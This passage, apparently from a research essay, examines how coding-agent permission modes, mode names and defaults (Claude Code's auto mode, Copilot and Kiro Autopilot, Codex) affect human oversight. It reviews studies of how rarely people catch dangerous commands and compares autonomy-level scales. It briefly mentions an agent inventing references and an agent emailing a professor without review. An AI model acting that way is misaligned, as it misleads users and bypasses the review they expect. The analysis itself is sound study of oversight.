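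The 97% approval rate does not prove this, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But people can reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach. They may also leave the commands to the agent on purpose. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

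Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

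In the earlier example, a $1 check that found 60% of errors prevented $3 of loss. A check that finds 13.6% would prevent only $0.68, so it would be worth $1 only if an uncaught error cost more than about $150. This is a reason not to rely on frequent prompts, whatever the product is called. But the testers had no code of their own to lose, and people working on a real project may read more carefully. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start, so fatigue alone may not explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

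Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change because it sells Claude Code and presents auto mode as a way to leave its newer models running for hours. It reports that auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program), but these people had chosen auto mode and may have been more productive anyway. The company compared auto mode with how users typically treat prompts, which is a low standard. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Its August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

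Many users had already abandoned the old default. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For these users, auto mode could mean more checking than before, although a model does the checking. The new default matters most for people who had never chosen a mode.

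Anthropic announced the change of default a week before it took effect, so the announcement could not include how many people went back to manual approval. Switching back takes only a few presses of a keyboard shortcut. If hardly anyone did, that would suggest the default has a strong influence, although people may also have kept auto mode because Anthropic had told them it was safer.

A default can also come with another choice. In Visual Studio Code's window for managing agents, a programmer can have an agent work in a separate copy of the project. According to Microsoft, those sessions always use Allow all. A programmer may choose this only to keep the agent's edits apart from their own, but it also removes the approval prompts.

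### Do alarming mode names put people off?

Claude Code users can skip all permission checks by typing an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions" when they start the program. In the settings, the same mode has the milder name "bypassPermissions". Other companies use plainer or more attractive names for similar arrangements. The table compares Claude Code with GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Amazon's coding program Kiro:

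| Who normally approves risky actions | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Manual | Manual permissions | Default Permissions | Supervised |
| A second AI model | Auto | Assisted permissions | Auto-Review | None listed |
| Nobody | Bypass permissions | Allow all; Autopilot | Full Access | Autopilot |

GitHub Copilot and Kiro both have a setting called Autopilot. Programmers have to select it in Visual Studio Code, but it is the default in Kiro, even though Kiro's documentation page *Autopilot* recommends Supervised mode for new users.

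"Autopilot" also means different things in the two products. Kiro's Autopilot still stops for any type of action that the user's rules require it to ask about, while Visual Studio Code's doesn't stop even for the agent's own questions. Someone who learned the word in one program could easily misjudge the other.

"Auto mode" sounds much like "Autopilot", but it includes a reviewer that Autopilot lacks. "Auto-Review" is clearer because the name at least includes the word "review". "Assisted permissions" has the same ambiguity that Abraham and colleagues found in "Assist".

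A quarter of Claude Code sessions started without permission checks, even though the name of that mode includes the word "dangerously". This figure doesn't show whether the name deterred people, because nobody knows how many sessions would have started that way under a neutral name. Some people may also have heeded the warning by using the mode only where the agent could do little damage. Microsoft, for example, tells programmers to use a similar Claude setting only in an isolated environment without internet access. Others may have turned the mode on through the settings, where the word "dangerously" does not appear.

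None of these companies' pages reports a test of whether a mode's name changes how people use it. None of the research on agents described here compares one mode name with another, though an independent study may exist. GitHub renamed its permission levels, but it also changed the set of levels, so a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Does more involvement lead to better supervision?

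Settings determine how often people have a chance to correct an agent, but people do not always use the chance well. He and colleagues compared four groups in their experiment with everyday tasks. One group left everything to the agent, another could edit its plan, a third checked each step as the agent carried it out, and the fourth did both. The agent had the same name and abilities throughout. The table shows how often three of the six tasks, and all six together, ended with the right result:

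| Task | No involvement | Plan only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting and changing alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

User involvement helped only at the stage where the agent had gone wrong. In the currency exchange task, the plan put both transactions into one step, so the agent left one out unless the user split the step. In the Japan trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only people who checked the steps could correct this, and more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong result. In the alarm task, people who could edit the plan sometimes introduced mistakes into a correct one. Across all six tasks, the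 differences between the groups were not significant.

Three of the tasks began with a flawed plan. Between 79% and 97% of people who could not edit the plan trusted it, depending on the task and group. People who could edit it judged the resulting plan correctly no more than 27% of the time. Editing also took more mental effort and left people less confident in the plan.

In a simulation by He and colleagues, people who said they had more experience with automated assistants trusted the agent more and were slightly worse at judging whether its results were right. The correlation is weak and relies on people's own reports, but it is a reason not to assume that experienced users of Claude Code supervise it well. The simulation used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and no real money changed hands. A current agent would make fewer mistakes of this kind, though people might find the remaining ones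 harder to spot.

People might catch more errors if the agent's work were easier to inspect. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants worked on several tasks at once using the agent's usual display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

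The second study compared three ways of summarizing finished work. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed, though the summaries covered different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A plausible account of how the agent worked can therefore give people a reason to stop checking, as a flattering name can.

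For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant screenshots and text. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

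When participants caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7, against 3.6). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement contributed to this. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. It may also have overestimated how well people supervise agents in everyday use, because participants knew they were supposed to look for errors.

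### One agent, five levels of caution

People do not supervise everything an agent does in the same way, even when its name and settings stay the same. For *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to do five tasks with invented documents. None had used it before. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5:

| Task | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
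|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking which version of an assignment to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stood out because the agent sent it without showing it to the student first, which all 20 students mentioned as a concern. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have paused for review. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but students were content for the agent to do it without asking. The agent only told them which file to submit, so they could check for themselves before doing anything.

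The researchers conclude that high stakes alone do not make people want to approve an action. They suspect it matters more whether people can undo the action and whether somebody else will see it, but the email differed from the other tasks in both ways at once. Students who wanted to be asked were also only stating a preference. Nobody recorded whether they would have read the email carefully if the agent had shown it to them, and Claude Code's users seem to approve most of what they see.

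The students' ratings of how much supervision each task needed did not differ significantly. The students may have wanted one chance to reject the email rather than closer supervision throughout. A mode that covers a whole session, such as Autopilot or Manual, cannot provide only that one check unless the user also sets rules for particular actions.

### How do these effects compare in size?

No study described here varied both an agent's name and its default setting, so nobody can say how much of a change in supervision is due to each. The Claude Code data show that supervision can change a great deal under one name, but they don't rule out an effect of the name itself. The name "Claude Code" might have made every user somewhat more or less cautious from the first session, and comparing new and experienced users of the same product would not detect that.

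A rough comparison between studies suggests that the task seems to matter much more than the title. The students' wish for OpenClaw to ask first was about two standard deviations stronger for the email than for the assignment check. In Yanit's experiments, changing "task assistant" to "task manager" raised people's willingness to use an AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, the two studies asked different questions, and the student study had only 20 participants and one email task.

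The best evidence on how names affect the share of errors people catch comes from the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. The only drop was about seven percentage points, among managers whose companies list agents on their org charts. The share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught was about 12 points lower late in a session than early on. The contrast is greater in relative terms, because the testers' detection rate was already low and fell by more than two-thirds, while the managers' rate was about a fifth lower. But reviewing a budget for 20 minutes is very different from approving commands, and only Wiles and colleagues clearly assigned the condition they were comparing at random.

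These comparisons suggest that tasks, defaults and repeated prompts often have larger effects than a change of wording. In the survey of car owners, too, Super Cruise's hands-free design seemed to matter more than its modest name. For AI agents, this is a judgement based on studies that measured different things, and it could be wrong for a particularly misleading name.

Names and defaults may also depend on each other. A name is most likely to influence people when they are choosing between modes, and a default lets them skip that choice. Somebody who starts using Kiro may be in Autopilot without having read the word, while a Visual Studio Code user has to pick Autopilot from a menu. But a name may also help a company change the default. Users might have objected more if Anthropic had made a mode called "skip manual approval" the default, even if it worked exactly like auto mode.

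A software company could separate the effect of a mode's name from the effect of its default setting by randomly assigning new users to four groups. Two groups would see the mode called "Autopilot" and two would see it called "Run without asking". In each pair, one group would start with the mode on and the other with it off. The company would then record who changed the setting and, in a safe test project, how many planted errors each group caught. If the name works mainly by influencing people's choice of mode, it should matter most where the mode starts off. If it also makes people less watchful, those who start in "Autopilot" should miss more errors than those who start in "Run without asking", even though both groups have the same permissions.

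## What do the proposed autonomy levels for AI agents measure?

A mode called "Autopilot" still stops for some actions in Kiro but for none in Visual Studio Code. Numbered autonomy levels could be clearer than such names if everyone used the same scale, but researchers have proposed at least ten scales for AI agents, and these rank different things.

Suppose a coding agent maintains the software of an online shop. It plans its own work, edits files in the repository (which holds the program and its history), and writes and runs tests without asking. It asks the programmer only before it deploys a new version, which makes the changes live for customers. This agent is at level 2 on one published scale, level 3 on another, level 4 on a third and the top level on a fourth.

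A good scale would tell people when they have to step in. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how much the agent would do.

### From undersea vehicles to AI agents

Grading automation is much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the remote control of underwater vehicles. Their scale of automation had ten levels, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's AI agents by risk. Later researchers became interested in the levels between full human and full computer control, which some hoped would keep operators involved and aware of what was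 happening. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment on these intermediate levels.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four. They rated automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic. When the coding agent prepares a new version of the shop's software, it gathers and analyses the information, then deploys the new version once the programmer agrees. The approval prompt therefore involves a person in only one of the four functions, the decision to deploy, although that may be the one that matters most to the shop's customers.

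Many recent scales instead borrow from the six SAE levels for cars, but they sometimes change what a level means. *Data Agents* (2026) adapts the levels to AI systems that work with databases and, like SAE International, calls Level 3 "conditional". However, a Level 3 data agent works under human supervision, whereas a Level 3 car does not need any. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has only three levels for medical agents. At Level 2, the agent breaks a task into parts and chooses its own tools, but a clinician reviews the results before acting on them. Someone who knows the car levels could misjudge how closely to supervise either kind of agent.

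### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by what is left for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has already adopted their five levels:

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the user can step in | Example from 2025 |
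|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user | The user, with help from the agent on request | At any time, since the agent does nothing without a request or approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2, collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | At any time, by editing the agent's work or taking it over | OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent |
| L3, consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Mostly the agent | At any time, by pausing the agent or asking for changes, but perhaps not by taking over | GitHub Copilot's agent |
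| L4, approver | The agent | The agent | When the agent is stuck or needs approval | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5, observer | The agent | The agent | Only by switching the agent off in an emergency | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The AI model, its tools and the computer are the same at every level, so only the division of work changes.

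At L1, the user decides to look for reports before looking for data. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes a report when the user asks, and offers to complete lines of code as the user types. At L2, the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. The user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis. When the agent cannot open an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to skip it. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over the job.

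At L3, the agent does most of the research but asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further. The user can comment on its findings or tell it to redo a step, but may not be able to do the step themselves. At L4, the agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It stops to ask the user for a password, or to confirm that the report should be a list of bullet points. The L4 agent has already chosen the format and needs only a yes or no, whereas an L3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report. At L5, the agent delivers a finished report without asking the user anything.

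The examples in the table show that a product's name is a poor guide to its level. Feng and colleagues think the word "copilot" suits L1, where the agent stays in the background until the user needs it, but they put GitHub Copilot's agent at L3. Selecting Autopilot in Visual Studio Code now moves the same product close to L5, because that mode answers the agent's questions. OpenAI's Operator is at L2, although "operator" is the name of the user's role at L1.

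### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. A developer can make a capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weaker one work alone on a simple, well-defined task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent has. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

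The settings of today's coding agents support this argument. A Claude Code user can switch from approving most commands to approving none while the model and its tools stay the same. However, developers share the decision with users, who choose modes, and with company administrators, who can rule some modes out. The same product may therefore have different levels in different offices.

The separation is less clear where the agent must judge for itself when to involve a person. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints, where the program always pauses at the same step however good the agent's work is, from escalations, where the agent pauses because it has concluded that it should not continue alone. A developer can add a checkpoint to any coding agent before it deploys code, but telling an agent to ask about anything risky relies on its ability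 to recognize risk. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem at L4.

The proposed test of autonomy, called an assisted evaluation, also depends on the agent's capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and it counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it fails, a user helps a little more in each round, beginning with approvals and rejections (L4) and then adding advice (L3), until the agent passes. The agent's level is determined by the least help it needs to pass.

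Suppose two models run in the same program under the same rules, and the pass mark is 80% of a set of coding tasks. One model completes 85% of the tasks alone, so it counts as L5. The other completes 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 82% with advice as well, so it counts as L3. The design decisions are the same for both, so the two-level difference comes entirely from capability. Raising the pass mark to 90% would take the better model out of L5 without any change to the agent. The test does detect some design decisions, because an agent that waits for an approval nobody gives will fail the first round. But it mainly measures how much help an agent needs, which is not how Feng and colleagues define autonomy.

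*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) explicitly links autonomy to capability. Its main scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI) compares AI systems with skilled adults. A second scale describes how people and AI work together, from Level 0, where people use no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to Level 5, "AI as an Agent". Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels. For example, Level 4, in which the AI leads and a person gives guidance, is likely to become workable with a general system that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults on most tasks.

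Morris and colleagues add that a capable system need not have much autonomy. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people learning to drive will still need one that leaves the driving to them. Feng and colleagues agree about capable systems, so any disagreement between the two groups would be about weak ones. Morris and colleagues list the capabilities a system needs before a way of working could succeed, but a company can still give a poor agent a great deal of freedom.

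In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil propose a rule for companies that limits an agent's autonomy according to its capability. They rate capability from C1 to C5 and the autonomy a company allows from A1 to A5. Capability sets the maximum, so a C3 agent can have no more than A3. The company chooses a level up to that maximum based on the risk, whether people can undo the agent's actions and who will be responsible for them. Advanced coding agents are at C4, but a company might allow one only A3.

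The maximum may be too strict for simple systems. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table limits every C1 system to A1, where it acts only when a person calls on it. The calculator agent that runs all day in the background would probably break this rule, though it could do little harm.

Feng and colleagues' claim holds for what an agent is allowed to do, but whether the permission is wise still depends on how capable the agent is. Safin and Balta point out that a task may need a person's approval with one model but be safe without approval when a better model makes fewer errors.

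The names of the levels can also cause confusion. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant at L3 is the user, who advises an agent that does most of the work. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the consultant at Level 2 is the AI, which helps only when a person calls on it. Morris and colleagues also reserve the word "agent" for full autonomy, which they listed as not yet unlocked. Companies use the word for products that ask permission before every risky command.

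### Scales that rank something else

Some definitions of autonomy do not mention the user's role. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), defines a system as autonomous if it can change its own goal or intended use without outside control. The online shop's coding agent has no autonomy by this definition, however many files it edits, because it works towards goals that the programmer sets.

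Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving levels into a scale from A.0 to A.5 but argue that autonomy is only one of four properties that matter. The second is efficacy, or how much an agent can affect its surroundings. The third is how complex its goals are, and the fourth is generality, meaning the range of tasks it can handle. They rated four systems:

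| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both rated A.3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo can only place stones on a board, while Claude can operate a computer. Somebody who saw only the rating might supervise both the same way.

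The efficacy rating combines the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment, such as a game, has strict boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who act on what it produces. In a physical environment, it handles objects directly. A limited impact in a physical environment is rated E.3, the same as a moderate impact in a mediated one. These categories leave out much of what AI agents do. For example, an agent can change a live website without relying on a person to act or handling a physical object.

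*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) is about agents that sometimes know better than their users, like a guide dog that refuses to lead its owner in front of a car. Its scale runs from L0 to L5 and emphasizes the agent's own judgement. An L2 agent can do well-defined parts of a job alone. An L3 agent can do more and also decides when to hand control back to a person. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if it finds unexpected bleeding. At L4, the agent has full autonomy all the time within set limits, and a person can override it.

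Mirsky's L3 requires an agent to monitor its own limits and start the handover itself, not just get stuck and wait for help. A powerful agent can therefore get a low rating. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent emails, ran commands on a computer and managed files by themselves, but it places them at L2 because they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the program just displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses which of two paths the program takes. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and how to use it. At the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next, and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The levels describe how developers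 build a system, and the table that lists them does not separately cover a person's approval.

Safin and Balta keep Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and add five levels of agency, which describe the reach of an agent's actions:

| Agency level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| L1 | Work only with the information somebody gives it |
| L2 | Use safe local tools, such as running code in a sealed environment |
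| L3 | Read outside sources without changing them |
| L4 | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft |
| L5 | Make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment |

The two ratings can differ widely. An agent that reads new laws all day and posts summaries for staff has high autonomy but little reach. One that updates official records, but only when an official starts each step, has low autonomy but high reach. Safin and Balta treat the need for approval as part of autonomy, and how hard an action is to undo as a property of the action itself. For example, a payment is just as hard to recover if a person approved it.

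Rating an agent's actions is not always easy, because the same email tool can deserve different ratings depending on who receives the message. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent in a public office emails each incoming document to the department responsible for it. They rate these emails as reversible (L4), partly because the recipients can correct mistakes. The students who used OpenClaw, however, wanted it to ask before it emailed a professor.

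*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines another scale, from A0 to A4, for how independently an agent takes consequential actions. An A1 agent can only analyse and propose. An A2 agent needs approval for consequential actions, an A3 agent takes them on its own within set limits, and an A4 agent can also pass some of its authority to other agents. The paper presents these levels as specific to its own system.

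### One coding agent on nine scales

The online shop's coding agent can now be rated on each scale, but the ratings depend on a few details. The program enforces the rule about deployment, so the agent does not have to remember it or judge when it applies. The agent never asks for help with anything else, even when a task is beyond it. The programmer can stop the agent at any time. A bad deployment is hard to undo because it may already have changed customers' orders.

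None of the scales' creators rated this agent, so the table is an interpretation of their definitions. The last column shows what happens if the company changes one permission and lets the agent deploy without asking:

| Scale | What it ranks | Asks before deploying | Deploys without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Automation of four functions | Three automatic, decision shared | All four automatic |
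| Feng and colleagues (L1–L5) | How little the agent involves the user | L4 | L5 |
| Safin and Balta (L1–L5 twice) | User involvement; reach of action | Autonomy L4, agency L5 | Autonomy L5, agency L5 |
| Zheng and colleagues (A1–A5, C1–C5) | Permission; capability | A3, C4 | A4, C4 |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (A0–A4) | Independence in consequential actions | A2 | A3 |
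| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (0–5 on four scales) | Autonomy; efficacy; goal complexity; generality | A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.2 | A.4, efficacy unclear, GC.4, G.2 |
| Morris and colleagues (0–5) | How people and AI work together | 4 | 4 |
| Mirsky (L0–L5) | Independence, including the judgement to hand back control | L2 | L2 |
| Mitchell and colleagues (five steps) | The model's control over the program | Top step | Top step |

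Some of the disagreement is only about numbering. L4, A.3, A3 and A2 all describe an agent that does most of its work alone but needs a person for the most important actions. Feng and colleagues have three levels below this one and start at 1, so they call it L4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also have three below it but start at 0, so they call it A.3. The other two scales have two levels below it, and it is A3 on the scale that starts at 1 and A2 on the scale that starts at 0. A buyer would probably assume that an agent with an A2 certificate needs more supervision than one with an L4 certificate, although it might not.

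The A2 rating also assumes that only deployment is consequential. If repository edits are too, the agent is rated A3 for edits and A2 for deployment. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem because their A3 covers both kinds of action. At that level, an agent can act without approval if people can reverse what it does, and their example is a coding agent changing a repository.

Mirsky's low rating reflects a difference in what the scale measures. The coding agent stops before deployment only because the program makes it. It would stop there even with a perfect update, but would keep editing if it had misunderstood the whole task. To reach L3, it would have to notice the misunderstanding and call the programmer. Whether it would do this may be more useful to know than whether it asks before deploying, for somebody deciding how closely to watch the agent during the day.

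Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts the agent at the top level because it writes new code and runs it whenever it tests its work. It would be there even if it asked for approval before every edit. However, their text describes fully autonomous agents as able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent that runs its tests in a sealed environment and cannot deploy code on its own arguably belongs one level lower. The difference matters to their argument because they oppose developing fully autonomous agents but see more promise in partly autonomous ones. Taken literally, their table would put almost every current coding agent in the group they oppose.

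Morris and colleagues give code-generating models as an example of Level 2, where the AI has a substantial role but acts only when a person calls on it. The shop's agent also waits for a task, but then it chooses the files, edits and tests while the programmer only gives guidance, which fits Level 4 better. The Level 2 example probably reflects the programming tools of 2023, which mostly suggested code for a person to accept. A label based on the type of product would have gone out of date as the product changed.

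Two of the scales rate the agent's effect on the world, and they also disagree. Safin and Balta's agency scale gives the coding agent the maximum rating because a deployment is hard to undo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve their top efficacy rating, E.5, for systems with comprehensive control over a physical environment. The table rates the coding agent E.3 because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave that rating to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also worked mostly through people but could operate a computer. The coding agent's generality is G.2 because its work is limited to software, though the model inside it could probably do much more.

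### Which ratings change when the agent stops asking?

Letting the agent deploy without asking removes the programmer's last chance to prevent a bad update, and the ratings that depend on approval all rise by one level. The agent's model, tools and capability stay the same, as does the reach of its actions, since it could already deploy once the programmer agreed. Mirsky's rating doesn't change because the agent is no better at recognizing its limits, and Mitchell and colleagues' rating was already at its maximum.

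The agent also stays at Level 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale. Their Level 5 agent works without continuous oversight but consults people when it should, which this agent does not do. Removing a safeguard is therefore not enough to make an agent fully autonomous on their scale, though it can be on Feng and colleagues' scale, where L5 requires no particular skill.

Even the ratings that change do not fit perfectly. At Feng and colleagues' L5, the user has no control except an emergency switch. The agent behaves like an L5 agent, but the programmer can still edit the shop's files or give it new instructions, which are some of the controls an L2 collaborator has. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, the agent might stay at A3 if the company could quickly restore the previous version of the shop after a bad update. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale has no suitable category for the agent, which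 now changes the live shop without a person in between but does not act on the physical world.

The rating is also uncertain if a second AI model takes over the approvals, as in Claude Code's auto mode. The programmer is then no more involved than if nobody approved anything. Safin and Balta treat handing a person's task to another agent as an increase in autonomy, so they would probably rate the system L5. But the definition of A2 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* allows either human approval or "equivalent external confirmation". If a second model's approval counts as equivalent, the agent stays at A2, so the same change could raise its rating on one scale but not on the other, even though both concern approval.

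Safin and Balta's public office made a change of this kind. At first, an expert had to confirm where each document should go before the agent emailed it. As the document classifier became more accurate, the office dropped this check and had the agent refer a document to an expert only when the classifier's confidence was low. Safin and Balta rate the agent L5 for the documents it sends on its own and L4 for the ones it refers. Its level can therefore change from one email to the next, which a single label for the product would not show.

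The online shop could instead block the agent from deploying updates and have the programmer deploy them. On Safin and Balta's scales, the agent's agency would fall from L5 to L4, because people can undo its edits to the repository. Its autonomy would rise from L4 to L5, because it would have nothing left to ask about. It would have the same autonomy level as the version that deploys without asking, even though it could no longer release a faulty update to customers by itself.

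## Do standard labels help users or draw false boundaries?

The online shop's coding agent has a different rating on almost every scale. If all sellers adopted the same scale, users would at least see the same label everywhere, but they would still have to understand it, and it would have to reflect how much supervision the agent needs. Critics of autonomy levels doubt that one number can do this, and some think it does harm by drawing lines in the wrong places.

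### Do people understand the SAE levels?

*Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, reports a July 2018 survey of 292 drivers by MIT AgeLab and Consumer Reports, a US organization that tests products. Each driver saw either the six SAE levels or a plainer version written for consumers, with a name and a definition for every kind of technology. The researchers asked drivers which of four tasks they would perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. Each task was worth one point, so random guessing would score about two out of four.

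| SAE level | Consumer term | Average score with the consumer term | Compared with the SAE term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intervention Technology | 3.1 | Lower |
| 1 | Assisted Driving | 3.5 | Higher |
| 2 | Supervised Driving | 2.6 | No clear difference |
| 3 | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | 2.5 | Higher |
| 4 | Conditional Self-Driving | 1.6 | Lower |
| 5 | Driverless | 3.1 | No clear difference |

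People understood the ends of the scale better than the middle with both versions. The result for Level 2 is the most worrying because drivers have to supervise at that level. People did no better with "Supervised Driving" than with "Partial Driving Automation", even though the first label seems to describe the driver's job plainly and the second has a definition that includes phrases such as "object and event detection and response subtask".

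The consumer definition may have been part of the problem. It described technology that performs all the driving tasks, including "monitoring all road and vehicle conditions", but requires human supervision. A careful reader could wrongly conclude that the car does the monitoring.

The score for "Conditional Self-Driving" was lower than random guessing would produce, which suggests that many people read the question differently from the researchers. The definition described a car that does all the driving in limited conditions, such as on highways, so someone who pictured the rest of the trip could reasonably answer that they would steer and brake. The comparison at Level 3 is also doubtful because a test vehicle with a professional supervisor is different from a car that hands control back to its owner. The higher score therefore does not mean that the consumer version explained Level 3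 better.

Seppelt and colleagues also gave different groups the same consumer definitions under different names and concluded that the name made only a marginal difference. The largest gap was at Level 5, where people scored 3.1 with "Driverless" and 2.4 with "Autonomous Driving". The groups took the survey in separate rounds, so they may have differed in other ways.

Because people had such trouble with the middle levels, the researchers suggested replacing all six with two words, "driving" and "riding", but they did not test this idea. The two words would make clear who is responsible for safety in most cars. Level 3 fits neither word well, because someone who thinks of it as "riding" might fall asleep and miss a request to take over.

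The survey probably overestimates how well the public understands the levels, because every participant had a definition in front of them, and a buyer who sees only "Level 2" in a brochure does not. But the average participant was over 60, and younger drivers might have done better.

### Putting the driver's role on the display

Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute (BASt) explains automation to the public by calling the person a driver at SAE Levels 1 and 2, a "user" at Level 3 and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. This "user" role solves the problem with "riding" because the person may do other things but has to remain available.

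Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested whether a car's display could make these roles clearer. They showed 37 BASt employees from outside the automotive engineering division short videos of displays for seven automation systems. One group saw descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode", and for most systems a reminder, such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw names modelled on real products, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders.

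| Share of correct answers about | Descriptive names and reminders | Marketing names only |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own role | 73% | 50% |
| Who does which part of the driving | 68% | 53% |
| How the person could behave | 68% | 51% |
| Which activities the system permits, such as napping | 53% | 44% |

Only the difference for permitted activities could easily be due to chance. People may understand that they must "remain available for takeover" without knowing whether they are allowed to watch a film. When Czupi and Shi asked participants to sort the systems by level of automation, six of the 19 people given descriptive names got the whole order right, compared with none of the 18 given marketing names.

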